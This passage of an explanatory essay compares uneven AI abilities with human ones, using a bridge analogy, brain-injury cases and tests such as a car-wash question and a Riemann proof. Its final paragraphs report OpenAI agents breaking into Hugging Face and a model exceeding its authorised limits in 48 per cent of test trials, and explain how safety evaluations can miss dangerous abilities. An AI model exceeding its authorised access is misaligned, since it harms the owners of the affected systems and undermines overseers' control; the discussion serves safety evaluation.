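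Adding a pylon in the middle of every span shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the longer ones still make up 80 per cent of the bridge. Gans uses this to explain how surprising failures persist while average scores improve. The conclusion depends on where the new pylons go. Putting one in each span reduces the average span underfoot to 3.4 metres. Putting both in the 8-metre span reduces that average to about 2.5 metres and makes the bridge more even. Developers can therefore reduce jaggedness by looking for the largest gaps, provided they can find them.

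People have hidden weaknesses too, but we know roughly what to expect from a colleague because we have met many other people. A person can also warn us about a weakness. Mineault and colleagues report that current models consistently overestimate their abilities, so we can't rely on a model's confidence to tell us where it is weak.

### What human dissociations contribute

H.M., D.F. and the three men with aphasia show that many abilities humans usually have together can exist separately, at least in adults who have already learned them. This weakens one argument for expecting AI to have all of these abilities, which is that they can't exist separately. We therefore shouldn't assume that a system able to prove a theorem must also be able to drive, remember yesterday's conversation or notice that a car has been left at home.

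These cases do not show that an AI profile is humanlike. H.M. lost one important kind of memory but kept most of his other abilities. A model might share one weakness with him and another with D.F. while resembling neither. If one person in 10,000 had each weakness, and the two were independent, only one in 100 million would have both, even though doctors had documented each separately.

Even if an AI's profile of abilities matched a human's, the mechanisms behind the two profiles could differ. In Chilson and Schwitzgebel's terms, a system can be outwardly familiar and inwardly strange. Language models provide more direct evidence than brain-injured adults about which abilities a system can acquire without the others. But that evidence is imperfect, because the models learned from texts written by people who had the full set of abilities.

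Across the five questions, AI unevenness resembles human unevenness in some respects. Its gaps are no larger than some caused by brain injury, and changes in wording affect people too. But models' combination of abilities, how they acquire them, and how widely they share the same weaknesses are much less like anything in healthy people.

### What one success or failure tells us

We can infer more about other abilities from a person's high score than from a model's, because the correlations behind that inference come from data on people. Correlations among models let us infer only that a model that beats its predecessors at one task will probably beat them at another, not that it will reach a human level at either.

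A success is also evidence of an ability only if it came from using that ability. Mitchell describes a network that classified skin lesions accurately, partly by noticing rulers, which were more common in pictures of malignant lesions. She also points out that tests for people assume the test-taker has not memorised large parts of the internet. The Riemann proof avoids both problems, because no proof existed to memorise and a computer checked every step. It shows that Claude can produce exceptional mathematics when working with an expert, but it does not show that Claude will give sensible advice about a car.

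One strange failure is equally limited evidence. According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, sceptics took the car-wash answers to confirm that AI is not very intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply to such arguments that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody treats this as proof that humans lack general intelligence. One failure does refute the claim that a model never makes such mistakes. Failures on many unrelated everyday tasks would also count against the model's generality, since Chilson and Schwitzgebel define generality by the range of goals a system can achieve.

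Which evidence matters most depends on how the model is used. Coey notes that one success is enough when the result is easy to check, as with a proof, but one failure may be too many when the harm is irreversible. Coey also warns against waiting for a model's worst performance to reach human level before taking the model seriously, because its best performance will be far beyond human level by then.

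Safety evaluators face both problems. When a model fails a test for a dangerous ability, they may only have asked in the wrong way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right car-wash answer in none of 20 trials with one long prompt, which on its own would suggest a true success rate below about 14 per cent. With the short instructions, it was right every time. Evaluators therefore need to try several prompts, tools and amounts of reasoning before they conclude that a model lacks an ability.

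A good result on a test for harmful behaviour can mislead evaluators. After OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model stays within its authorised limits when a task is very hard or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, exceeded those limits 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement on that test. But if a model committed no violations in 100 trials, for example, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, and the rate could be higher in other settings. Evaluators could also adapt Li and colleagues' method by adding a version in which the same action is authorised, to find out whether the model recognises the limit or just avoids that action everywhere.

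An AI system's weaknesses can also make it seem safer than it is. Morris and colleagues suggest that a very jagged system may be less able to carry out a complex plan alone, because it needs people to fill its gaps. Suppose a harmful project has ten steps, and a model has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at each of the first nine but only a 20 per cent chance at the tenth. Alone, it would complete the project about 18 per cent of the time. If a person with a 95 per cent chance of success took over the tenth step, the figure would rise to about 87 per cent, so an evaluation of the model alone would miss most of the risk.
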